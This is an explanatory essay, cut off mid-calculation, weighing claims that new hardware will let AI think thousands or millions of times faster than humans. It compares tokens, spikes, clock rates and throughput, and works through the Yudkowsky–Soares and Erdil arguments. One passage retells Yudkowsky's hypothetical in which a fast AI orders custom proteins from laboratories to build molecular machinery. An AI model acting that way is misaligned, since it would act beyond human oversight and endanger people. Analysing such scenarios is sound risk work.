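# Claims that new hardware will let AI think far faster than humans, and how to weigh them

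## What "thinking faster" means and how claims about it are supported

In March 2026, the American hardware company Great Sky announced that it will eventually build machines that have more neurons and connections than the human brain and run "a million times faster than biologics" (Great Sky, 2026). The company makes brain-inspired chips from superconducting circuits that exchange signals as light, and by "biologics" it evidently means brains. Taken at face value, a factor of a million would let a machine do a year of human thinking in about half a minute.

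Claims of this kind are common in writing about artificial intelligence, and the predicted speedups vary widely. In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected language models in 2030 to work about 5 times as fast as people. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. These estimates may be compatible, because they are not all based on the same comparison.

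"A million times faster" compares two speeds, which must be in the same unit, but Great Sky's announcement gives neither speed. The phrase could mean that the artificial neurons fire a million times as often as real ones, that signals cross the machine in a millionth of the time, or that the machine answers a hard question a million times faster. The neurons could easily fire that fast without the machine answering questions that much faster.

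### The vocabulary of speed

An ordinary processor works in step with a timing signal. Its clock rate is the number of cycles of that signal per second, about a billion or more in modern processors. A single cycle is often too short to complete one multiplication. Latency is the delay between asking for a result and getting it. Serial speed is how fast a chain of steps runs when each step needs the result of the one before. Throughput is the total work done per second across all the tasks running at the same time.

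A launderette shows the difference between serial speed and throughput. Thirty washing machines can wash thirty loads in the time one machine takes to wash one, so their throughput is thirty times higher. But a single shirt still has to be washed, then dried, then ironed, and the other machines don't get it back to its owner any sooner.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also have a serial chain. They write text in tokens, which are often a short word or part of one; Steinhardt uses a ratio of four tokens to three words. To produce each token, the model runs once through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. Each pass needs the token from the previous one, so a model cannot normally write the end of an answer before the middle. A model's serial speed is therefore usually measured in tokens per second per user, which is how fast it writes one answer.

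Latency and serial speed are easy to confuse, because dividing the length of a short answer by the total wait mixes the two. When Steinhardt's collaborator Lev McKinney timed models in 2023, he separated latency from speed by having the models count upwards to various lengths and fitting a straight line to the times. The line's intercept gave the delay before writing began, and its slope gave the time per token.

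Operators can also trade serial speed against total output on the same hardware. Dean calculates this tradeoff for 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips running one large model. If the operator runs as many copies as memory allows, 440,000 copies each write 45 tokens per second. If the operator instead spreads each running model over ten chips and gives it few tasks at once, 1,000 copies each write 1,350 tokens per second. Serial speed rises thirtyfold, while total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. A claim about the "speed" of such a system is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of these numbers it refers to.

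Some writers think throughput is the better measure. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, suggests that AI cognition would be faster "in some important sense" if all AIs together did far more arithmetic than all human brains together. That would matter, but it is a claim about quantity, and having a thousand researchers is different from having one who thinks a thousand times faster.

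### How fast people are

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and most of them are quiet most of the time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average rate in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few spikes per second. Rates recorded in living human cortex are often lower. The review *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* gives 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second as typical and notes that other studies found 4 to 7. It attributes the spread mostly to differences in how researchers detect and sort spikes. But the cells that carry signals out of the eye can fire 50 spikes per second in response to strong stimuli, and a single optic nerve fibre can signal the time of a visual event to within a millisecond.

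The claimed speedup depends on which biological figure is chosen for comparison. An artificial neuron that fires a million times per second is ten million times faster than a cortical neuron that fires once every ten seconds, but only a thousand times faster than the millisecond timing of the optic nerve.

Signal speed within the brain varies just as much. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, thick nerve fibres in a cat's limbs and body conduct at about 50 metres per second, and fibres in monkey cortex at up to 27. The fastest long fibres in the human brain appear thick enough to conduct at about 30 metres per second, which would carry a signal 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, stimulated the brains of 17 patients through implanted electrodes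 and found mainly slow connections, with rare fast ones among them. Signals travelling sideways within the cortex are slower still, and *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* collects estimates of 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second for the cat. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200 million metres per second, roughly 7 million times as fast as signals in the fastest fibres in the human brain and a billion times as fast as a signal crossing cat cortex at 0.2 metres per second.

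Reaction time covers everything from seeing a signal to moving a finger. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton reported that young people responded to a visual signal in under 190 milliseconds. Recent large studies find longer times, and Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, attribute part of the increase to delays in the computers that run the tests. Reaction time is a latency, and much of it comes from the eyes, nerves and muscles, so it is a poor guide to how fast anyone reasons.

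Rates in words are more useful for comparison with language models. Zheng and Meister give 120 words per minute for an advanced typist and 160 as the recommended pace for narration. Steinhardt adds about 300 for reading. For silent thought, he cites a study by Korba that found about 380 words per minute if one counts the clipped fragments in which people talk to themselves, and about 4,200 if one expands every fragment into a full sentence. Steinhardt uses 380, mainly because most of the other rates are close to it, and converts it to 500 tokens per minute, or a little over 8 per second.

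AI forecasters often use a rounder figure of 10 tokens per second for human thought. It comes from Dean's *Compute Forecast*, which leaves it implicit. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a human thinks at 10 words per second. Elsewhere, Dean pairs an average of about 20 times human speed with a model writing 230 tokens per second, which implies 11.5 tokens per second for a human. Dean offers no measurement for either number and treats words and tokens as roughly interchangeable. The figure is close to Steinhardt's, so it is probably fine as a rule of thumb, but it is not a neuroscience finding.

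### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's own estimate uses a different unit, bits per second. They count the distinct outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, with each bit doubling the number of possibilities. In their example, a typist hits 10 keys per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

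People process information at similar rates in very different activities. A Rubik's cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one champion memorised an arrangement in roughly 5.5 seconds before solving the cube blindfolded, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A record-holder who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The full list runs from about 5 bits per second, for choosing between responses in a laboratory, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects at a glance, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude figure. Speech appears at both 13 and 39 bits per second, probably mainly because the studies count information differently.

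The estimate deliberately leaves a lot out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks, but pointed out that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person puts out. So the number describes the rate at which a person's decisions show up in their actions, and it would be a mistake to use it for the amount of computation inside the brain.

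The paper does support comparing human deliberation with a machine's serial speed, provided that deliberation is itself serial. People appear to handle central tasks one at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another.

Converting bits to tokens requires another assumption. In *Ultra Instinct* (2025), the roboticist Eric Jang equates 10 bits per second with one token per second from a vocabulary of 1,024, because choosing among 1,024 equally likely tokens takes 10 bits. Tokens in real text are far from equally likely, and the typist at 120 words per minute produces about 2.7 of them per second, at under 4 bits each.

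Now take a hypothetical model that writes 1,000 tokens per second. Its speed-up factor, the ratio of its speed to a stated baseline on a stated task, depends heavily on the human on the other side:

| Human baseline | Tokens per second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits per second, at 10 bits per token | 1 | 1,000 |
| Typing, 120 words per minute | 2.7 | 375 |
| Narration, 160 words per minute | 3.6 | 280 |
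| Reading, 300 words per minute | 6.7 | 150 |
| Inner speech in fragments, 380 words per minute | 8.4 | 120 |
| Forecasters' rule of thumb | 10 | 100 |
| Inner speech expanded to sentences, 4,200 words per minute | 93 | 11 |

The machine is the same in every row, and only the human activity changes. Typing is a sensible comparison for drafting a letter. Inner speech is closer for working through a problem silently, though the 4,200 figure counts words that nobody actually thought. None of the rows is quite fair. Steinhardt notes that a model's output is both its thinking and its writing, that it is sometimes material a person would produce much more slowly, such as code, and that models also tend to use more words than people to do the same work. Where data exist, it is better to compare how long a person and a machine take to complete the same task than to compare words.

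### From a faster part to a faster job

Even a sound speed-up factor for thinking does not carry over to a job that includes other things. The standard formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that can be sped up, s is how many times faster that part runs, and S is how many times faster the whole job runs.

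Suppose a chemistry project takes 100 days, 80 of them thinking and writing and 20 waiting for experiments, so that p is 0.8. If thinking and writing become 10 times faster, the project takes 28 days and S is about 3.6. If they become a million times faster, it takes about 20 days and S is about 5. The second speedup saves only 8 more days because the experiments still take 20. For the whole project to go 1,000 times faster, the parts that cannot speed up would have to take less than 0.1% of the original time, or about two and a half hours.

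The same arithmetic applies inside a computer. If a processor spends half its time calculating and half waiting for data from memory, making the calculation infinitely fast would only double its overall speed.

The law assumes that the job stays the same. A very fast thinker might spend the equivalent of years planning so that it could run two experiments instead of twenty, which would shorten the 20 days. How far people or machines can rearrange work in this way is an empirical question.

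### Four grades of support

Evidence for a speed claim can be anything from a calculation on paper to a stopwatch on a finished job.

A feasibility argument is reasoning that known physics allows a machine, without showing that anyone can build it. In *LLMs can be faster*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that electronic and light-based circuits switch far faster than neurons, and that there is "no law of nature that human thought is a natural speed limit". If such an argument is sound, the claim is not impossible, which removes the quickest reason to dismiss it. But physics permits many machines that nobody will ever make, and the argument does not establish when this one could be built or at what price.

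In a component demonstration, someone builds a part of the proposed machine and tests it, alone or in a small circuit. A successful test shows that the part works at the speed its makers measured, which removes one possible reason for the machine to fail. The whole machine may still be much slower than the part because, by Amdahl's law, whatever remains slow will limit its overall speed. The connections between thousands or billions of parts can also fail in ways that a test of one part cannot reveal.

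A system demonstration measures a complete machine on the kind of work the claim is about. McKinney's timings were of this sort, although the task was counting upwards, which few people buy a language model to do. A good system demonstration shows how fast a particular machine does particular work, but not whether the output is any good. Steinhardt makes this point by describing his future model as a "sped-up worker" with an unfamiliar mix of skills, and warns against picturing a sped-up human.

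The strongest evidence is a measured gain on useful work, found by timing people as they do a whole job to the same standard with and without the machine. These times include the waiting, checking and correcting that a count of tokens leaves out. The gain can be expected to hold for similar jobs under similar conditions. A job with a longer wait for experiments or for another person's approval needs its own measurement.

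Each grade applies to a particular speedup factor on a particular task, so a company or a technology can have several grades at once. Great Sky already has chips, but the million-fold figure describes machines that the company expects only in the long term. If someone measured a fivefold gain from a new chip on a real job, that would be excellent evidence for a factor of five. Reaching a million would take a further factor of 200,000, which would need separate evidence.

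## The argument from fast transistors to fast minds

The million-fold figure is older than Great Sky's claim. Writers on AI risk have used it since at least 2008, often alongside a factor of 10,000. The usual argument for both figures is that electronic parts work far faster than neurons, so a machine that used them to do what a brain does should think faster too. But it is hard to work out how much of that speed would be left once the parts had done a neuron's job.

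### Minds sped up a million times

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that physics allows a brain to run a million times as fast as a human one, so that it would experience a year in about 31 seconds. He did not predict that the first human-level AI would run at that speed.

The factor of a million comes from heat, not from switching speeds. Yudkowsky's post *true sources of disagreement* explains that neurons give off about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation (one signal crossing one connection between neurons) as the theoretical minimum for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He concludes that it should be "possible to run a brain at a million times the speed" without exotic methods such as quantum computing. He argues only that this is feasible, and doesn't describe a circuit that could do a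 neuron's work.

In one scenario in Yudkowsky's chapter, a fast AI orders custom-made proteins from laboratories and uses them to start building molecular machinery. The AI gets its first results in about a week, which it experiences as 19,500 years (the correct figure is nearer 19,200). It spends most of that week waiting for laboratories and couriers, so even here the outside world limits its speed at first. The chapter also cites the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who questioned the value of speed by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would "add up to any human insight".

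The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided that problem through his definition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, where "much" means something like "multiple orders of magnitude". The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does, running on fast hardware.

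Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's examples of two speeds. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation would get through a book in seconds and need only an afternoon to write a doctoral thesis. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since a millionth of a thousand years is just under nine hours. Bostrom also says a mind at the lower speed would see a friend's dropped teacup fall for "several hours", which is an exaggeration. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes to that mind. The cup would have to fall nearly six metres for the drop to seem to last three hours.

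Both factors are suppositions about what a mind at that speed could do, and Bostrom does not derive them in this passage. The supporting evidence comes a few pages later, in a list of the advantages of digital hardware. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises two of these advantages as machine components that are ten million times faster than neurons and communication that is about two million times faster. The first ratio compares a processor running at 2 billion cycles per second with a neuron firing at most 200 times per second. The second compares the speed of light with the speed of signals in the fastest nerve fibres.

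A third point on Bostrom's list supports the argument more strongly than either ratio. Because neurons are slow, the brain cannot perform much more than a hundred sequential steps in a second. *plenty of room above us* (2011) makes the same point. To recognise a face in half a second, the brain must do an enormous amount of work in parallel, in a few dozen rounds. A machine that could do each round as a single fast step would finish almost at once.

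Some versions of the argument ignore how much happens in each step. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and infers that "all else being equal" AIs could think a million times faster than people. But a neuron may do much more between spikes than a processor does in one cycle. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* makes some allowance for this. It assumes brain-like circuits that need about a thousand clock cycles per thought, which it equates with a million-fold speedup. That speedup follows if a human thought takes about one second. But a hundred neural steps can fit into a second, so each step would get only ten cycles, barely enough for one multiplication on an ordinary processor.

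### The factor of 10,000

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more generous allowance in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, can switch billions of times per second, while unusually fast neurons, they write, spike only about a hundred times per second. They suppose that doing the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, and conclude that a machine with modern hardware could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person.

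The calculation, taking one billion for the switching rate, is:

S = f / (r × k) = 10<sup>9</sup> / (10<sup>2</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup>) = 10<sup>4</sup>

Here f is the number of operations the hardware can do in sequence each second, r is the number of spikes per second, and k is the number of operations in sequence needed to do the work of one spike. Engineers know f very well, since billions of working processors run at about that rate. Neuroscientists have measured r. The value of k is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

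| Operations in sequence per spike (k) | Speed-up factor (S) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 |

The allowance could therefore be a thousand times too small and the machine would still be ten times faster than a person. This margin is the best feature of the argument, and it makes small errors in the other numbers fairly unimportant. For instance, the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, puts the limit for even the fastest neurons at 100 spikes per second, although Bostrom gives a peak of 200. Using 200 lowers the factor to 5,000. Some neurons also time their spikes to the millisecond. If the brain's real steps are a millisecond long, there are 1,000 per second and the factor falls further, to 1,000.

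Faster parts would increase the estimated speed advantage. Individual circuits have switched in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, while a real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. Even if a machine built from such circuits needed 10,000 switches in sequence for each reaction, it would be over a million times faster than a brain. But only components have reached these speeds, and complete processors run at a few billion cycles per second, at least a hundred times slower.

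### The dispute over "1,000 transistor operations"

The passage in the book drew angry criticism. A pseudonymous commentator, Eigengender, called it an "egregious error", and another critic called it "utterly false". They mainly objected that a neuron does far more computing than 1,000 transistor operations could reproduce.

If the phrase means 1,000 transistors each switching once, the critics are clearly right. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates, and a simple gate has four transistors, so one multiplier needs about 20,000 transistors. A thousand could not complete even one multiplication. By one critic's rough estimate, a neuron has 1,000 incoming connections, and a simulation needs at least one arithmetic operation for each of them every time the neuron fires. That critic thought the true number of transistor operations could be in the billions.

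Defenders replied that the critics had misread the sentence. They took "1,000 operations" to mean 1,000 consecutive clock cycles, with any number of transistors switching during each cycle. The arithmetic comes out at 10,000 only on this reading, and the supplement supports it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* describes hundreds of transistors that represent the state of one neuron and change 1,000 times "in series" whenever it spikes. The book's wording was still poor, because "transistor operations" sounds like a count of transistors. "Clock cycles" would have prevented most of the argument. One defender guessed that the authors had avoided the term because they would have had to explain it.

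The critic who had written "utterly false" then withdrew the objection. Another reader accepted that the claim was about serial speed, but pointed out that the fast mind may need a very large cluster of chips if each neuron needs many thousands of transistors. In that case, one AI chip might not be enough to replace a brain, even though it has roughly as many transistors as a brain has neurons. The exchange did not settle Erdil's separate objection that total arithmetic is a better measure of thinking than serial speed.

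### How many steps a neuron needs

Once k means the number of steps in sequence, most of a neuron's complexity no longer weakens the argument. Suppose the neuron with 1,000 incoming connections multiplies each signal by the strength of its connection and adds up the results, which takes about 2,000 arithmetic operations. But 1,000 multipliers can do all the multiplications at the same time, and other circuits can then add the results in pairs, repeating this until they reach a total after ten rounds. If each operation takes 8 cycles, which is typical for a multiplication on some processors, the one multiplication and ten additions in sequence take 88 cycles, well within the allowance of 1,000.

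Real neurons are more complicated than this. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* starts with an even simpler model, in which every neuron is either firing or not and fixed circuits determine which ones fire next. A machine built this way would run at full transistor speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would think, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and fixed circuits could not learn. They chose the figure of 1,000 to allow for a spike whose strength changes through 999 interactions along its path, each depending on the one before.

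That allowance covers the information a spike carries, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors this computation takes, but say they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switches in series, because biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial. Their guess is reasonable, but they cite no measurement for it.

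The guess would fail if, for example, a faithful copy had to update each neuron every tenth of a millisecond, with each update depending on the last. The 10 milliseconds between spikes would then contain 100 updates. At 88 cycles each, they would take 8,800 cycles, and the speed-up factor would drop to about 1,100. If each update took 8,800 cycles instead of 88, the factor would be about 11.

The dispute did not overturn the premise that a machine can copy the brain's steps in fairly few serial operations, but the figure of 1,000 is still a guess. A factor in the hundreds or thousands looks plausible for the serial steps alone. The only support for this so far is a feasibility argument, since nobody has yet run a copy of a human brain at any speed. An AI that worked differently from the brain might need more or fewer steps, and the calculation cannot show which.

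### Enough hardware, and data that arrives in time

The 88-cycle calculation assumed a separate multiplier for each connection. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At 20,000 transistors per multiplier, that comes to 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> transistors, or nearly 30 million chips with 70 billion transistors each, before counting memory or wiring.

A designer could save hardware by having each multiplier handle 1,000 connections in turn. That would reduce the total to about 30,000 chips, fewer than AI companies already run in some clusters. But handling the connections in turn would take at least 1,000 cycles, the entire allowance for a spike. Since most neurons are silent at any moment, a design could skip much of the work if it could find the active connections quickly. The premise that enough parallel hardware exists is therefore believable for an expensive machine but false for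 a single chip.

The passage in the book does not address the remaining premise, that data can get where it is needed in time. One participant in the dispute who was mostly sympathetic to the book criticized this omission and suggested that moving information might be a greater bottleneck than computing with it. They also noted that wires still carry signals much faster than nerves do.

Another reader tried to illustrate the problem with numbers. The reader estimated that updating 7,000 neurons once, with all of them connected to one another, takes about 700 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would need about a millisecond, or a million cycles, to do this. That would be only ten times faster than neurons that spike every 10 milliseconds.

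The estimate is too high because it is based on multiplying two tables of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers. Updating the neurons once only requires multiplying one table by a list of 7,000 values, which takes about 98 million operations. At the rate the reader assumed, the chip could do that arithmetic in about 0.14 microseconds, some 70,000 times faster than the neurons. But the chip would also have to fetch 49 million connection strengths from memory. To run 10,000 times faster than the neurons, it would have to finish each update within one microsecond, which means moving about 100 trillion bytes per second at two bytes per connection. Correcting the arithmetic therefore strengthens the concern about data movement.

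The deadline also limits how far signals can travel within the machine. Light in a glass fibre travels 200 metres in a microsecond, so a signal crossing a large data centre would arrive late. This premise has the least support of the three. Modern chips can do fast arithmetic, but nobody has shown that a brain-sized network can exchange its results every microsecond.

### From 1,500 milliseconds to 10

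Gwern Branwen's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) bases its estimate on an existing machine, so the estimate doesn't depend on how neurons work. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, writing 1,500 tokens per second. Branwen lists ten ways to reduce latency and guesses that all of them together could cut the time for that task to about 10 milliseconds, making it 150 times faster.

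Some of the routes reduce how much the model has to write. Engineers could design a very terse programming language for it, or give it a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes only a few tokens. They could also shorten its written reasoning, or train it to do most of that reasoning internally in a few forward passes.

Other methods make each pass quicker. Engineers can distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. They can store a model's weights with less precision, merge its layers, or let it stop early on easy tokens. They can also run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best.

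The remaining approaches change the chip. Manufacturers could raise clock rates with more aggressive cooling, or build the model's weights permanently into the circuits so that the chip would not have to fetch them from memory. Branwen also suggests retraining a model until it becomes a single network of logic gates with no separate layers, and replacing electronics with photonics, which processes information with light.

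The baseline comes from a system demonstration, but the 10-millisecond figure is a guess, which Branwen introduces with "I wouldn't be surprised". The essay gives no measurement of the combined routes, and some of them may interfere with each other. One of its examples is a model "halved repeatedly a dozen times". If that refers to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would shrink to about 17 million, and it is far from clear that such a small model could still write the same program. Branwen proposes running ten copies and having another model choose the best answer, to recover some of the lost quality. The essay's imagined chip also runs at 100 billion cycles per second, many times the rate of ordinary processors.

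Much of the gain could come without any increase in tokens per second. In 1,500 milliseconds the baseline system writes at most 2,250 tokens. To write that many in 10 milliseconds, it would need a serial speed of 225,000 tokens per second. But if a larger vocabulary and a terser language reduced the program to 20 tokens, the user could get it in 10 milliseconds, 150 times sooner, at 2,000 tokens per second, which is only a third faster than the baseline.

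If a programmer would need an hour for the task, the Cerebras system is 2,400 times faster, and a 10-millisecond system would be 360,000 times faster. These speed-up factors apply only to one short program that a 2025 model could already write, whereas Bostrom's cover everything a human intellect can do. Branwen doubts that anyone would often need a complicated program in 10 milliseconds, and offers the example mainly to help readers imagine an AI that is much faster than people without being much more intelligent.

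## The argument that clock rates do not measure thinking speed

In January 2024, well before Yudkowsky and Soares published their comparison of transistors and neurons, Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip's clock rate is a misleading guide to how fast the models running on it think. Erdil was criticizing the crudest version of the comparison, which treats the ten-million-fold gap between clock rates and firing rates as a gap in thinking speed.

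### From one cycle to one token

Erdil's main example was the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Both are GPUs, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. An A100 runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second, so a cycle lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds. Very little happens in that time. Fetching a number from the small, fast memory nearest the arithmetic circuits takes about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next level of memory takes 200 to 350.

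A forward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications. In each one, the chip multiplies a large table of the model's weights by the numbers from the previous step and adds up the results. Because of memory delays and the time needed to start each operation, an A100 took at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles, for any matrix multiplication. One big enough to keep most of the chip's arithmetic circuits busy took about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 cycles.

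Erdil then assumed a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, each of which has to wait for the one before:

t = 100 × 2 × 100 µs = 20 ms per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the model writes 50 tokens per second. The chip can serve many users at once, but that doesn't get any of them an answer sooner. Erdil described this rate as not too far from human reading speed, but it is more than seven times faster than a person reading 300 words per minute, which is under 7 tokens per second. The 50-token figure was fairly accurate for GPU services in early 2024, but not for later services.

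Erdil's numbers also help explain why the ten-million-fold advantage mostly disappears. Suppose one matrix multiplication does roughly the job of one round of spikes in the brain. A fast neuron spikes every 10 milliseconds and an efficient multiplication takes 100 microseconds, so the machine's steps are 100 times faster than the brain's. But a person thinking at 10 tokens per second has time for only about ten rounds of spikes per token, while the model takes 200 steps. Because the model needs 20 times as many steps per token, it is only five times faster than the person.

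One commenter objected that the same criticism applies to neurons, because the time between two spikes doesn't match any useful piece of thinking either. That is true, but it is another reason to distrust the ratio of clock rate to neuron firing rate. The commenter's stronger point was that clock rate matters a great deal for a fixed design, because the same circuit with a clock 1,000 times slower takes exactly 1,000 times as long. Clock rate is misleading when used to compare two machines that do very different amounts of work per cycle.

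### Counting operations instead

Erdil preferred to compare throughput, in arithmetic operations per second. By Erdil's figures, the brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly as many as an H100, but uses 20 watts instead of 700. A forward pass of a leading model in early 2024 took 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so the brain has enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. On this measure, all 8 billion human brains have a combined capacity of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations per second.

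This measure is appealing partly because serial speed does not measure quality. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5 but was better at hard problems. Erdil pointed out that anyone who ranks GPT-4 above people for speed should also rank a calculator above GPT-4.

The result depends heavily on the figure for the brain, which is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, for the report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

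The plausible range comes mainly from counting signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections, and Carlsmith assumes that an average neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second, so the brain's connections carry 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives reasons the true number could lie outside this range. One very detailed computer model of a single neuron would imply about 10<sup>21</sup> for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, so a computer might not need to imitate every one. Scaling up from models of the retina gives from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on the model. Carlsmith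 found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing overall.

Putting Carlsmith's range into Erdil's calculation gives very different answers:

| Brain's operations per second | Tokens per second the brain could produce | H100s needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 to 100 | 0.01 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 100 |

At the low end, the brain has no clear advantage even over a model writing 50 tokens per second.

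Erdil's calculation also has a logical gap that a better estimate would not close. Carlsmith asks how much arithmetic is enough to match the brain, and warns that this does not make it the brain's "equivalent". Someone studying a steel bridge might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build another bridge across the same river. Fewer bricks might also be enough, and it would be odd to say that the steel bridge equals 100,000 bricks. Erdil's calculation also uses the estimate in reverse. It goes from what a computer needs to do a brain's work to how fast a brain could do a computer's work, but no one can run a language model in their head at even one token per second.

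A commenter made the related objection that a chip's operations per second measure the results it delivers to its user, while the brain's figure is a guess about what goes on inside it. Erdil asked whether the commenter would still object if future AI ran on specialised chips that, like a brain, could run only one network. The question is fair, because the abilities of AI systems depend closely on how much arithmetic goes into training and running them. Throughput is therefore a good measure of how much thinking a system can do, but it doesn't show how fast the system thinks.

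### Why GPUs are slow

The main reply to Erdil is that GPUs are designed to do as much total work as possible for the money, so their latency reflects an economic choice and not a limit on machines in general. Erdil's figures partly support this. If each of the 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds instead of 100, a forward pass would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would write about 1,100 tokens per second. But a single chip can reach that minimum only on small multiplications, so running a large model that fast would require splitting each multiplication among many chips.

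Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022) had already calculated how much operators could gain by processing inputs together. In one example, a small model has 16 weight tables, each 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. To process a single input, an A100 spends about 330 microseconds reading the weights from memory and only 1.6 microseconds on arithmetic. Processing 256 inputs together takes about 400 microseconds. The operator therefore has a strong reason to group requests, since 256 of them take only about a fifth more time than one.

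For a large model, Steinhardt proposed splitting each matrix multiplication across 512 to 2,048 A100s. Each multiplication would then take 4 or 5 microseconds, and a forward pass with 160 of them would take about 0.7 milliseconds, nearly 30 times less than Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds. An operator could go faster still by using the chips less efficiently. Cutting the share of time they spend on useful work by a factor of k would cut the time per pass by a factor of k<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the cost per token would make the model four times as fast. Steinhardt expected this to continue until communication delays of a microsecond or two per step limited the speed.

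Those delays matter a great deal. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled them for the research group Epoch. The chips that share a multiplication have to combine their partial results before the next one can start, and this takes longer when there are more chips. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, runs fastest on 42 H100s. For each token, the chips spend about 2.5 milliseconds reading weights and 4.2 milliseconds exchanging results, which limits GPT-3 to 148 tokens per second. By the same formula, 340 chips would generate only about 73 tokens per second, although engineers would probably connect that many chips in a more efficient pattern.

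A more detailed version of the model covers five systems, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, the fastest arrangement of H100s is only 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the one Erdil expects to suit customers best. These are predictions, but they suggest that operators could not run systems much faster on GPUs just by spending more. The important economic choice comes earlier, when manufacturers decide what kind of chip to make.

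### A multiplier for every connection

One commenter on Erdil's 2024 post, an engineer who worked on chips for running AI models, described a machine designed mainly for speed. In the brain, every connection has its own biological hardware, which the commenter assumed could handle one or two thousand signals per second. The machine, a silicon version of GPT-3, would likewise have a separate multiplier for each of the model's 175 billion weights, so it would never have to fetch a weight from memory or use one multiplier for several weights in turn.

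To estimate the size of this machine, the commenter took half the H100's advertised maximum of 1,979 trillion operations per second and divided it by the clock rate:

989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (1.755 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 564,000 multipliers per chip

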